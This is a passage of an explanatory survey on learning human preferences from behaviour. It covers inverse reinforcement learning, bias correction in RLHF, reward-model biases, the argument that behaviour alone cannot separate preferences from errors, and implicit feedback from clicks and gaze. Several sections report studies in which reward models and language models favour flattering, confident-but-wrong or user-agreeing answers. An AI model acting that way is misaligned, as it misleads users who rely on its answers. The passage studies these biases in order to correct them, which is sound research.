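| What the person's actions lead to | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

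When two answers are compared, the second row applies if the better answer wins more than half the time. The third row covers the people who picked the soothing answer 75% of the time.

A learner that assumes people always choose the best action has no such guarantees, because that assumption allows for no mistakes. Skalse and Abate were more surprised by the result for discounting, since researchers often choose the discount rate fairly arbitrarily. But their proofs count a reward function as wrong if it changes the ranking of policies even slightly. A nearly correct discount rate would presumably give a nearly correct ranking. They left that case for later work.

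Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also found that tiny errors in the model of the human can cause unlimited error in the inferred reward, but they showed this only with errors constructed to be as harmful as possible. They then proved that the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model if different reward functions produce different behaviour and the probability of the observed behaviour is "log-concave" in the reward, which rules out several separate peaks. Their tests supported this, both with simulated people who were short-sighted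 or wrong about how their environment worked and with real people landing a simulated spacecraft.

Both conclusions can hold under the logistic rule. With β = 1, if a small modelling error makes a 99% choice look like a 99.9% choice, the inferred reward gap rises from 4.6 to 6.9. At an even split, the same error of 0.9 percentage points moves the gap by only 0.04. If all choice probabilities stay between 10% and 90%, an error of one percentage point moves the gap by at most about 0.11. Modelling errors therefore matter most for choices that people almost always or almost never make. For close choices, the greater concern is whether an error pushes the share past 50%.

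### Lowering β where a bias seems likely

A single β can't reverse the sign of a reward gap, but a β that varies between labels can, because it can give a minority of labels more weight than the majority. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter et al.) uses this to counter cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have documented.

In the Linda problem, people read that Linda is 31, outspoken and concerned about discrimination, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

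A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability, D, that a cognitive bias influenced the recorded choice. The label then gets its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. On the larger of two datasets, Horter and colleagues set θ to 0.40 and k to 30:

| Estimated probability of bias (D) | β |
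|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 |

With these settings, β acts almost like an on–off switch. Suppose three labels with a D of 0.5 favour a biased answer, and one label with a D of 0.3 favours the correct answer. At the start of training, when the reward model scores both answers equally, each label pulls on the gap between their scores in proportion to its β. The three biased labels have a combined pull of 0.14, while the correct label has a pull of 0.95. If all four had the same β, the biased labels would together pull three times as hard as the correct one.

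The experiments used simulated labels. Horter and colleagues took questions designed to provoke cognitive biases and paired each correct answer with the answer that the bias would produce. They then generated three labels in favour of the biased answer for every one in favour of the correct answer. A reward model learned from these labels, and reinforcement learning trained the language model Mistral-7B on its scores. The larger dataset had about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, and the table shows how often the trained model gave the correct answer to 2,900 test questions:

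| Biased labels for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β set for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Mistral-7B was right 42.4% of the time before this training. With three biased labels for every unbiased one, fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than a value of 1, as expected from the arithmetic.

The 1.8% is far below the 25% of labels that were correct. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards whichever answer has the higher reward, so a 75% majority in the labels became a near-total majority in the model's answers.

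The method largely ignores suspicious labels instead of reversing them, so it learns mainly from the rest. This may be why its results get worse as correct labels become rarer. If every annotator were misled by a bias, it would have almost nothing left to learn from.

It also matters that the judge assesses the chosen answer as well as the question, because some people get the Linda problem right and their labels are especially valuable. In a test on the smaller dataset, the trained model was right 55% of the time when β depended on the chosen answer, but only 9% of the time when β depended on the question alone. In the second case, a question that tends to produce biased answers lowers β equally for correct and biased labels, so the biased labels keep their three-to-one majority.

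### What the judge has to know

The judge on the larger dataset was itself a version of Mistral-7B, and for some biases it rated the correct answer as the more biased one. Horter and colleagues fixed this by using 20 labelled examples of each of the 29 biases, 580 in total, to decide where to reverse the judge's scores. They also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ. The method therefore needs clean labels, but far fewer than training a reward model directly would.

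After this calibration, the judge identified the more biased of two answers 82% of the time. For 21 biases it was right more than 85% of the time, and the trained model's accuracy on these was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For another four, the judge was right less than 55% of the time, and accuracy rose by at most one percentage point. Horter and colleagues find it reassuring that a judge close to guessing did no further damage. A reliably wrong judge would be more dangerous, since it would discount the correct labels and keep the biased ones.

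Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling people's recorded choices could also be called paternalistic. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts may help people decide quickly, but a language model shouldn't inherit them and pass them on to users who may barely question its answers.

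The reply works well for the Linda problem, where one answer is logically wrong. It is less convincing when the supposed bias could be a preference. Someone who keeps attending a dull piano course because they have already paid for it may be committing the sunk-cost fallacy, or may just like to finish things. Every test question had an answer that the researchers treated as correct, so the results don't show how often the judge would overrule a real preference.

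### Biases that people do not share

A reward model can also acquire a systematic error that most people don't make. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority verdict on each pair with the verdicts of four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges.

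The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases overall. Disagreement was highest for vagueness and technical jargon, at more than half of cases. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and the list version 89.5% of the time, but lists caused the least disagreement because people liked them too.

People chose the flattering version about half the time, and so did the reward models, though not always in the same pairs. The general-purpose language models chose it about 75–85% of the time. A developer who uses these models instead of people to label data could therefore introduce a bias towards flattery that people didn't show.

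Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these leanings in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers was full of jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and the equivalent figure for lists was 65.5%. These preferences are modest, and the annotators may have had good reasons for them. The more expert of two answers often contains more technical terms, so people who choose it for its expertise will also tend to choose jargon, which a reward model can then learn to reward. When people compared answers that differed in little else, their choices correlated slightly negatively with the five features on average (−0.12), while the reward models' choices correlated clearly positively (0.36).

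To correct this, the researchers added training pairs that ranked the answer people had chosen above a version of the rejected answer rewritten to be, for example, vaguer. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the models had not overvalued before. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the RewardBench test hardly changed.

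### Corrections that go too far or move the problem

Corrections for length can overshoot in the same way. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths questions. They paired a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, then with the same correct answer padded to more than twice its length. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to discourage a bias toward longer answers, picked it less often when it was padded, choosing the short wrong answer instead.

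All five models preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding that phrase to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The models also favored a user's wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for padded answers and for short ones, took the difference, and removed that component from each answer's list before the model calculated its score. The same technique worked for expressions of uncertainty, and accuracy on a general test fell by less than one point. It failed for agreement with the user. Making the models less likely to accept wrong suggestions also made them less likely to accept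 correct ones, or had other drawbacks. Agreeing with a user is sometimes right, so a correction has to distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones.

Even a correction that works as designed may move the problem elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model on the scores of a reward model, with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Training without the penalty left its confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Once length was no longer rewarded, training pushed the model harder towards other features that the reward model scored highly.

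Developers usually check a correction by testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or went too far, even if the tester knows the true rewards. A language model trained on the corrected rewards will write new answers, which may be unlike any in the fixed set. Developers have to examine these new answers and measure several features at once, such as length, confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies of such corrections and found that none reported the evidence needed to show success. The unchanged RewardBench scores in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* are therefore only weak evidence that its correction had no side effects.

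A preference for long answers is not always an error either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings from the 1,396 PRISM participants with usable data. Participants had said at the start how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and safety. Features the survey never mentioned, including length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of those seven qualities.

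This could mean that length distracted people from what they cared about, but the text-based measures may also have been poor. People who said they valued a quality gave higher ratings to chatbots that other participants saw as strong on it, even though they didn't favour answers that scored higher on the corresponding text measure.

The participants' written comments are more direct evidence of a real preference about length. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even if they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. A single length penalty would not account for this difference, but Chen and colleagues could not estimate individual weights well because half the participants had six conversations or fewer. Information about the individual improved predictions of people's choices by at most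 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved them by 1.11.

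## Whether behaviour alone can separate preferences from errors

Every correction so far has relied on someone's judgement about which choices are mistakes. Experts check a small set of labels, for example, or researchers decide that a padded answer is no better than a short one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot work out people's errors from their behaviour without such judgements, even if it knows what a person would do in every situation.

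Suppose someone plays chess against a ten-year-old every Sunday and always loses. They may be trying to win but playing badly, or they may be losing on purpose so that the child wins. A helpful chess program should suggest better moves in the first case but not in the second.

### Behaviour as a reward function and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into actions, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. Together, the two must produce the person's policy.

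The first step of the argument is that many pairs produce the same policy. In the chess example, at least these five do:

| What the person values | How the person chooses moves |
|---|---|
| Winning | Badly |
| Losing | Well |
| Making exactly the moves they make | Perfectly |
| Avoiding exactly the moves they make | By always doing what they value least |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule that ignores value |

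Any reward function fits the observed moves if it is paired with a planner that produces those moves regardless of the reward. Observing more games can't rule out any of these pairs, because they all predict every move correctly.

Watching the same person beat adults at a chess club wouldn't settle the question, because someone who wanted to lose to the adults too, but was bad at losing on purpose, would also win those games. We dismiss that explanation because we assume people are roughly competent at getting what they want, and we can't learn that from the games themselves.

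A learner that knows the planner can infer much more from behaviour. Some ambiguity remains because adding a bonus for entering a situation and subtracting it on leaving changes the reward function without changing behaviour, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to an added constant. If the learner doesn't know the planner, no number of environments is enough to do this.

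Whatever a system does on the person's behalf, it could fall far short of what the person wants. Under some reward function that fits all the evidence, its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

The second step of the argument is that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories, doesn't help here. Scientists usually apply it when many theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

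Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the chess player's behaviour is a million bits long. No pair can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour. But the last three pairs in the table are barely longer, because each consists of the same program plus a short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever move this program picks".

The true pair also has to specify which of the person's choices are mistakes, and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and that the same person may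 judge differently after hearing an argument. The standard method halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit, so if these details made the true pair 100 bits longer than its rivals, it would start out about 10³⁰ times less probable.

One especially troubling rival to the true pair of planner and reward function reverses the sign of every reward and uses a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. The two changes cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and they add only a few bits to the program. If the chess player wants to win, the reversed pair describes someone who wants to lose but chooses moves as if they wanted to win. A system that adopted this pair would work against what the person wants.

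Methods for handling flipped labels and unreliable annotators avoid the same reversal by assuming that people are right more than half the time. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as choosing well, and conclude that every learner needs one.

### Objections to the simplicity argument

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair can be written as a single character, but they would have to know the true pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers any language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

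Other measures of simplicity don't help much either. Counting a program's running time doesn't penalise the planner that ignores rewards, since it runs as fast as the behaviour. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the explanation that the person values nothing, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the explanation that they value their own moves. Requiring the two to be equally complicated excludes both explanations, but a mixture that uses one planner-reward pair in some situations and the other in the rest could still pass.

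The weakest step is the claim that the true pair is longer than its rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture, and their evidence mostly shows that the true pair is complicated, not that it is longer than its rivals. If the brain contains something like a set of wants and a process that pursues them, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might consist of those two parts. The rivals would then be slightly longer, since they add an instruction to that program. Similarly, we could describe the universe with a trivial law and a starting state that lists every later event, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of physics.

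Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, doubts that human behaviour divides neatly into preferences and errors. In an essay on what he calls the "easy goal inference problem", he describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes shaped by evolution. If we ask what the brain is optimising, the most principled answer might be reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's preferences.

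Even a neat division would not rule out the reversed pair, which is almost as short as the true one. If the true pair were five bits shorter, it would start out 32 times more probable. But the reversed pair could equally be the shorter one, and no observation would change the odds between them. The objection therefore weakens the case against simplicity, but it doesn't show that simplicity can be used to distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

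Predictive accuracy can't separate preferences from errors either. Christiano imagines a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table predicts the person perfectly but doesn't mark which entries are mistakes. A system that only has to imitate the person can copy the whole table, but one meant to do better needs to know which entries to change.

### Adding psychology and people's own reports

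One remedy is to assume a planner based on what psychologists know about people. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues infer goals even from plans that fail, by assuming that people plan a little, act, and then plan again. For the chess player, such a model predicts mistakes such as falling into traps that take three moves of foresight to avoid. We can check these predictions by observation, but an adult who was losing on purpose and wanted to be convincing might make the same mistakes.

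In a later essay, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how much psychology a learner would need to be given. In his optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, which is enough for the learner to make sense of everything else people have written on the subject. In his pessimistic scenario, the categories are too entangled for this. He argues, for instance, that anchoring is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias. The learner would then agree with people on the labelled examples but go wrong elsewhere. More labels could show which scenario is correct, but only by comparing the learner's judgements with people's, so they couldn't show that people had labelled the biases correctly.

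Asking the chess player what they want would be easier than inferring it from their moves, but Armstrong points out that what people say is also behaviour, and that the simplest explanation of a dishonest politician's speech is not that it is all true. An adult who is losing to a child on purpose will say "I'm trying my best" if the child is listening. Using reports requires assuming that people are usually sincere and know what they want. We can check whether a report matches later choices, but a mismatch could mean that the report was false or that the choice was a mistake.

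Examining how a person reaches a decision might help more than observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a strong poker hand and is playing against Bob. The odds favour her, but Bob's confidence suggests that he holds the one hand that would beat hers. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may believe Bob has the better hand and want to flatter him by letting him win. Her action is the same in both cases, but the calculation behind it differs. Inferring her preferences from that calculation would require knowing what each part of it represents, which is much harder in a brain than in a labelled computer program.

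### Measuring errors where the reward is known

A learner can measure other kinds of error as Ghosal and colleagues measured β, by starting with tasks where it knows what the person wants. Rawat and Rust give an example from professional tennis. A server wants to win the game, so researchers can set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and infer what servers believe about their chances when they serve in each direction. Economists more often infer the rewards by assuming that people's beliefs are accurate, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. Without some such restriction, there are too many unknowns. For ten situations with two possible actions in each, their formula gives 211 unknowns to infer from 10 numbers that describe behaviour.

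Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner itself from data. They simulated people moving around small maps on which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, or tempted by nearby rewards, which some gave in to and others took detours to avoid. Each type came in two versions, one of which also made random (Boltzmann) errors.

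The learner used a neural network as its model of the planner, and Shah and colleagues trained it in two ways. In one, the network first learned from 7,000 maps with known rewards, then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. In the other, it saw no known rewards but started out as a nearly perfect planner, and training then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards, averaged over the types of simulated person:

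| What the learner assumed about the planner | No random errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| It is perfect | 87% | 47% |
| It follows the Boltzmann model | 75% | 85% |
| Learned from maps with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 87% | 86% |
| Learned, with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% |
| It is nearly perfect, with exact calculation instead of a network | 96% | 48% |

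The 3% is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. A learner that could choose both the planner and the rewards found pairs that explained the behaviour, but the rewards were almost useless.

Learning the planner helped mainly with people who made random errors. For the others, it did no better than assuming they acted perfectly. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because most of these people still reached the best square in the end, and the learner only needed to know which square that was.

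They conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from using a network, which only approximates planning. This fits the first column, where exact calculation scored 96%. But in the second column, exact calculation with the wrong assumption scored 48%, far below either learned planner.

Both methods that worked needed an extra assumption. One is that people plan almost perfectly, which nobody can check without knowing what they want. The other is that the researchers know the rewards on some maps and that people plan the same way on the rest. A researcher can partly check the second assumption by measuring people's errors on some tasks with known rewards and using them to predict behaviour on others. But the check is impossible on tasks where the reward is unknown, which is where it matters most, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different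 biases in different kinds of task. Someone's errors on a map, for example, may reveal little about their errors in judging medical advice. Shah and colleagues also used no human data.

### Combining several people or several kinds of feedback

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) avoid modelling the planner. They assume only an upper limit on how much reward each person loses through mistakes, then keep every reward function under which each person's loss stays within their limit.

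Suppose there are three answers, whose rewards add up to 1. One person always picks A, and the declared limit on their loss is 0.1 per choice. Then no answer can be better than A by more than 0.1. If a second person with the same limit always picks B, then A and B must be within 0.1 of each other, and C can't beat either by more than 0.1. Each new person can only narrow the set of possible reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that people with sufficiently varied behaviour can narrow it to those that fit an ideal person's choices, even if nobody in the group comes close to ideal.

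A reward function that values all three answers equally is never ruled out, because nobody can make a mistake if every answer is equally good. Kim and colleagues therefore need further criteria to choose a more useful one. Because at least this function always remains, the data can never contradict the declared limits. If the second person were careless and lost 0.5 per choice, the method would discard the true reward function without any sign of a problem.

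Another option is to compare different kinds of feedback from the same person, such as what they do and what they approve of, as Sammy Martin suggested in reply to Armstrong's essay. Someone may keep watching videos until two in the morning but approve of an app that stops at eleven. If their preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must come from a bias in the watching, the approval or both. Martin accepts that the learner would still need some labelled examples of biases, though perhaps fewer. The comparison doesn't show whether the watching or the approval is the mistake, and it misses any bias that affects both. It also assumes that the preference stays the same, but a tired person at two in the morning may want something different.

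### People who are still learning what they want

Most of these methods treat the planner as fixed, but people also get better at choosing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers most. A method that treats the early choices as considered judgements will overestimate how much this person likes the other kinds.

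Their weakest assumption is that the person has low regret. Regret is the total reward a person loses by not choosing the best option every time, and low regret means the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. This assumption is enough to find the best option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a recommender that always repeats the person's last choice loses in total at most 1 more than the person does.

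But low regret reveals almost nothing else. Someone who watches only thrillers has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy every kind of film equally. A recommender can't distinguish these cases, but it would need to if the thrillers ran out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can recover the full reward function from the assumption of low regret alone.

The recommender can learn much more under a stronger assumption. Suppose that the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using their current estimates of how much they like each kind of film, and that these estimates approach the truth quickly enough. The recommender can then infer the rewards from how often the person chooses each kind. If β is 1 and they choose thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and documentaries 10%, the reward for thrillers is higher than for comedies by ln(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25, and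 the reward for comedies is higher than for documentaries by about 0.7. This determines the reward function except for an added constant, but only because β is known.

The early exploration distorts these percentages, but its influence fades. If the person's own errors shrink at a typical rate, quadrupling the number of choices roughly halves the recommender's average error. The guarantee is weak for films that the person hardly ever picks, where small errors in the percentages matter most. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that a similar guarantee holds for how closely the recommender can match the person's choice probabilities.

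A recommender system can detect that someone's choices have become stable, but not whether they reflect what the person likes best. A viewer who gave up on comedies after three bad ones would look the same as one who had watched hundreds and preferred thrillers. Offering the first viewer a good comedy might reveal the difference, if their reaction shows whether they enjoyed it.

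## What clicks, edits and silence reveal

Streaming services and chatbots rarely ask users how they reacted to something. They infer it from the interaction log, the stored record of what a system showed or said and what the user then did. Logs contain far more evidence than explicit feedback does, since only 1–3% of chatbot users press buttons such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to an estimate that Chang and colleagues cite. But each trace in a log has several possible explanations:

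| Trace | What it may show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking a link | The user wanted what it described | It was at the top of the page |
| Spending a long time on an answer | The answer was worth reading | It was confusing, or the user left the room |
| Copying an answer | It was useful | The user wanted to check it elsewhere |
| Editing a draft | The changed part was wrong | The user knew something the system didn't |
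| Regenerating an answer | The first one was poor | The user was curious about alternatives |
| Leaving | The user gave up | The user had what they needed |
| Choosing quickly between two answers | One was clearly better | The user read neither |
| Resting the mouse or eyes on a passage | It was interesting | It was hard to understand |

Users may also say what was wrong in their next message, but most of a log consists of actions like these.

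An edit is especially informative because it lets us compare the system's version with the user's. Suppose a chatbot drafts an email, and the user changes "Dear Sir" to "Hi Tom" and sends it. The user evidently preferred the second greeting. But the chatbot may not have known Tom's name, so the edit doesn't show that it chose badly. The edit also doesn't show that the user liked the rest of the email. People fix a flaw only if the improvement is worth the effort, so a slightly clumsy paragraph and a perfect one can both go unedited.

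### Answers that nobody copied

When a user does nothing at all, the learner has even less to go on. In the model of Wang and colleagues, copying requires both liking an answer and having a reason to copy it, so only one of four combinations leaves a trace:

| | Would copy a good answer | Would not copy any answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | Copies it | Does nothing |
| Dislikes the answer | Does nothing | Does nothing |

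The log contains no definite dislikes, because people may like an answer without copying it. An uncopied answer is more likely to have been liked if it is of a kind people rarely copy even when they like it, such as small talk. A learner that treats every uncopied answer as a failure will therefore underrate small talk relative to facts.

Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, makes two estimates for each answer: the chance r that the user likes it, and the chance t that the user is in a situation where they would copy a good answer. If the user copies the answer, the method counts it as liked. If not, Bayes' rule gives

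chance that the user liked it = r × (1 − t) / (1 − r × t)

Suppose a factual answer and a piece of small talk each have an 80% chance of being liked (r), and nobody copied either. The chance that a user copies an answer they like (t) is 90% for the factual answer and 10% for the small talk. Without a copy, the chance that the user liked the factual answer falls to 29%, while the chance for the small talk falls only to 78%. ImplicitRM uses these percentages as labels to train the reward model, updates its estimates of t in a similar way, and repeats both steps.

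The researchers tested this on simulated behaviour. They took three datasets in which the quality of each answer was known, and hid the labels of all the answers that their simulated users did not copy. The table shows R², where 1 means perfect predictions:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every uncopied answer counts as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best rival method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
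| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Removing either part of the correction lowered R² on HelpSteer from 0.31 to between 0.22 and 0.24. The correction helped most when few satisfied users acted. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the simplest method was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the good answers, but only 0.10 when they copied 90%. Better reward models also led to safer chatbots. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.93 on the safety test HarmBench after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 0.91 for the best rival and 0.84 for the simplest method.

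Real logs will be harder to interpret than the simulated ones. In the simulation, a user's chance of acting depended on whether the answer was good, not on the type of question, so the test did not recreate the contrast between facts and small talk. The simulated users also never copied a bad answer by mistake, which Wang and colleagues leave to later work.

A deeper problem is that the log shows only how often people copy an answer, which is r multiplied by t. If users copy an answer 8% of the time, r could be 80% and t 10%, or r could be 10% and t 80%. The chance that a user who didn't copy the answer liked it is 78% in the first case and 2% in the second. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is right on average if its estimates of the four combinations are right. But their formulas treat r and t the same way, so swapping the two estimates would fit the log equally well. Training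 found useful values in the simulations, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will on real logs.

### Correcting for what users saw

Search engines have a similar problem, because people click a result only if they see it and want it. But a search engine can move a result up or down the page, which changes the chance that people see it without changing the result itself.

Suppose a search engine shows two results 1,000 times each. Users always see the first result, but they look as far as the fifth only 20% of the time:

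| | First result | Fifth result |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Times seen | 1,000 | 200 |
| Clicks | 300 | 100 |
| Clicks per time shown | 30% | 10% |
| Clicks per time seen | 30% | 50% |

The first result gets three times as many clicks as the fifth, but the fifth is more appealing to those who see it. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for the difference in visibility by dividing each click by the propensity, the chance that the user saw the result. The fifth result has a 0.2 chance of being seen, so each click on it counts as five, and its 100 clicks count as 500 out of 1,000.

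*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) showed how to train a ranking system with these weights. The method adds up only the weighted clicks, so missing clicks don't need to be interpreted. The paper proves that the total is right on average if the propensities are correct and users have some chance of seeing every relevant result. Accidental clicks make the total wrong but don't change which ranking comes out best, as long as users who see a result are more likely to click it if it is relevant, and these click rates are the same at every position.

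To estimate the propensities, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result with a randomly chosen lower one before showing the page. Suppose users click the results that normally come first 30% of the time, but only 6% of the time when a swap puts them fifth. Because the results are the same, the drop must come from the position, so users see the fifth position 20% as often as the first. This gives only the ratio between the two positions, which is enough for a ranking system.

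They tried this on a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped results among the top 21 positions, and they estimated propensities as low as about 12% of the first position's. A ranking system trained on about 7,200 weighted clicks did significantly better than the engine's hand-tuned one.

Swapping results shows some users a worse page. Developers can instead look for results that have already appeared in several positions, for example because the company was testing two versions of its ranking. They can't simply compare the average click rates of different positions, because search engines already put more relevant results higher up, as *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) points out. The first position gets more clicks partly because its results are better, and developers who compared the averages would wrongly attribute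 the whole difference to visibility.

### When the chance of being seen is small

Weighting becomes unreliable when few users see a result. Suppose users see a result 1% of the time, and half of those who see it click. In 1,000 showings, we would expect five clicks, each counting as 100, which gives an estimated appeal of 50%. But two clicks would give 20%, and eight would give 80%. Chance alone produces two or fewer clicks, or eight or more, about a quarter of the time. An error in the propensity also distorts the estimates. If users actually saw the result 2% of the time, every estimate would be twice as high as it should be.

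A common remedy, called clipping, raises any propensity below a chosen minimum to that minimum. With a minimum of 10%, each click counts as at most ten, so two clicks give an estimated appeal of 2% and eight give 8%. The estimates vary much less but are far too low, which is unfair to results that few people see.

In simulations, Joachims and colleagues found that ignoring position worked better than unclipped weighting when there was little data. As data increased, weighting kept improving, while the results of ignoring position hardly changed. Overestimating small propensities did little harm, but underestimating them could do a lot.

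A result's position affects more than whether people see it. People may click the top result because they trust the search engine, even if they have seen a better one below it. Dividing by the chance that someone saw a result doesn't correct for this trust. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) criticises most existing methods for combining all such effects in a single propensity.

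The largest public test of these methods was disappointing. The Chinese search company Baidu released logs of 1.2 billion search sessions, along with expert judgements of nearly 400,000 search results. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet et al., 2024) found clear signs that users favoured the top positions. Correcting for this made clicks easier to predict, but did not consistently produce rankings that the experts judged better. Other choices, such as how to describe each result to the ranking system, made much more difference.

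The corrections may have missed other biases, or the experts and users may have wanted different things. Hager and colleagues conclude that the value of the corrections depends on how one measures success. A method can recover what users would have clicked on an unbiased page and still fail to find what experts consider relevant.

### Reading time and response time

Chatbots usually show one answer at a time, so developers have fewer clicks to use and may turn to timing instead. A fast choice can indicate a strong preference, but logs often record only when the answers appeared and when the user clicked, so reading time and decision time are combined. Suppose someone takes two seconds to decide when one answer is clearly better and four when the answers are about equally good. If reading takes 20 to 60 seconds, a two-second difference in the total reveals almost nothing about how strong the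 preference was.

A long pause before choosing suggests a weak preference, but a long time spent reading one answer suggests that the person likes it. A learner therefore needs to know what the person was looking at, which mouse and eye movements may help to show.

In the mouse and gaze study by Chang and colleagues, participants chose a topic they probably knew only by name and asked chatbots at least three questions about it. About ten times a second, software recorded the mouse's position and used a webcam to estimate which character the person was looking at. In 695 cases, participants saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. A random forest, a model that combines many simple decision trees, predicted the choice from features such as how long someone spent on each answer and how far they read.

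The reported rise in accuracy from 55% to 64% may be too large, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons later used for testing. Accuracy was 61% with every feature included, and that six-point rise is a safer estimate of what the traces add.

Mouse data was more useful than gaze data. Removing it lowered accuracy from 64% to 61%, while removing gaze data lowered it only to 63%. One reason is that people had to move the mouse over a long answer to scroll through it, so mouse movements indicated how far they had read. For short answers, the model relied more on gaze. People also read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one, and a model that doesn't account for this could treat an effect of layout as a sign of quality.

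Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with DPO. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the answers out of 10:

| Source of the preferences | Average improvement in score |
|---|---|
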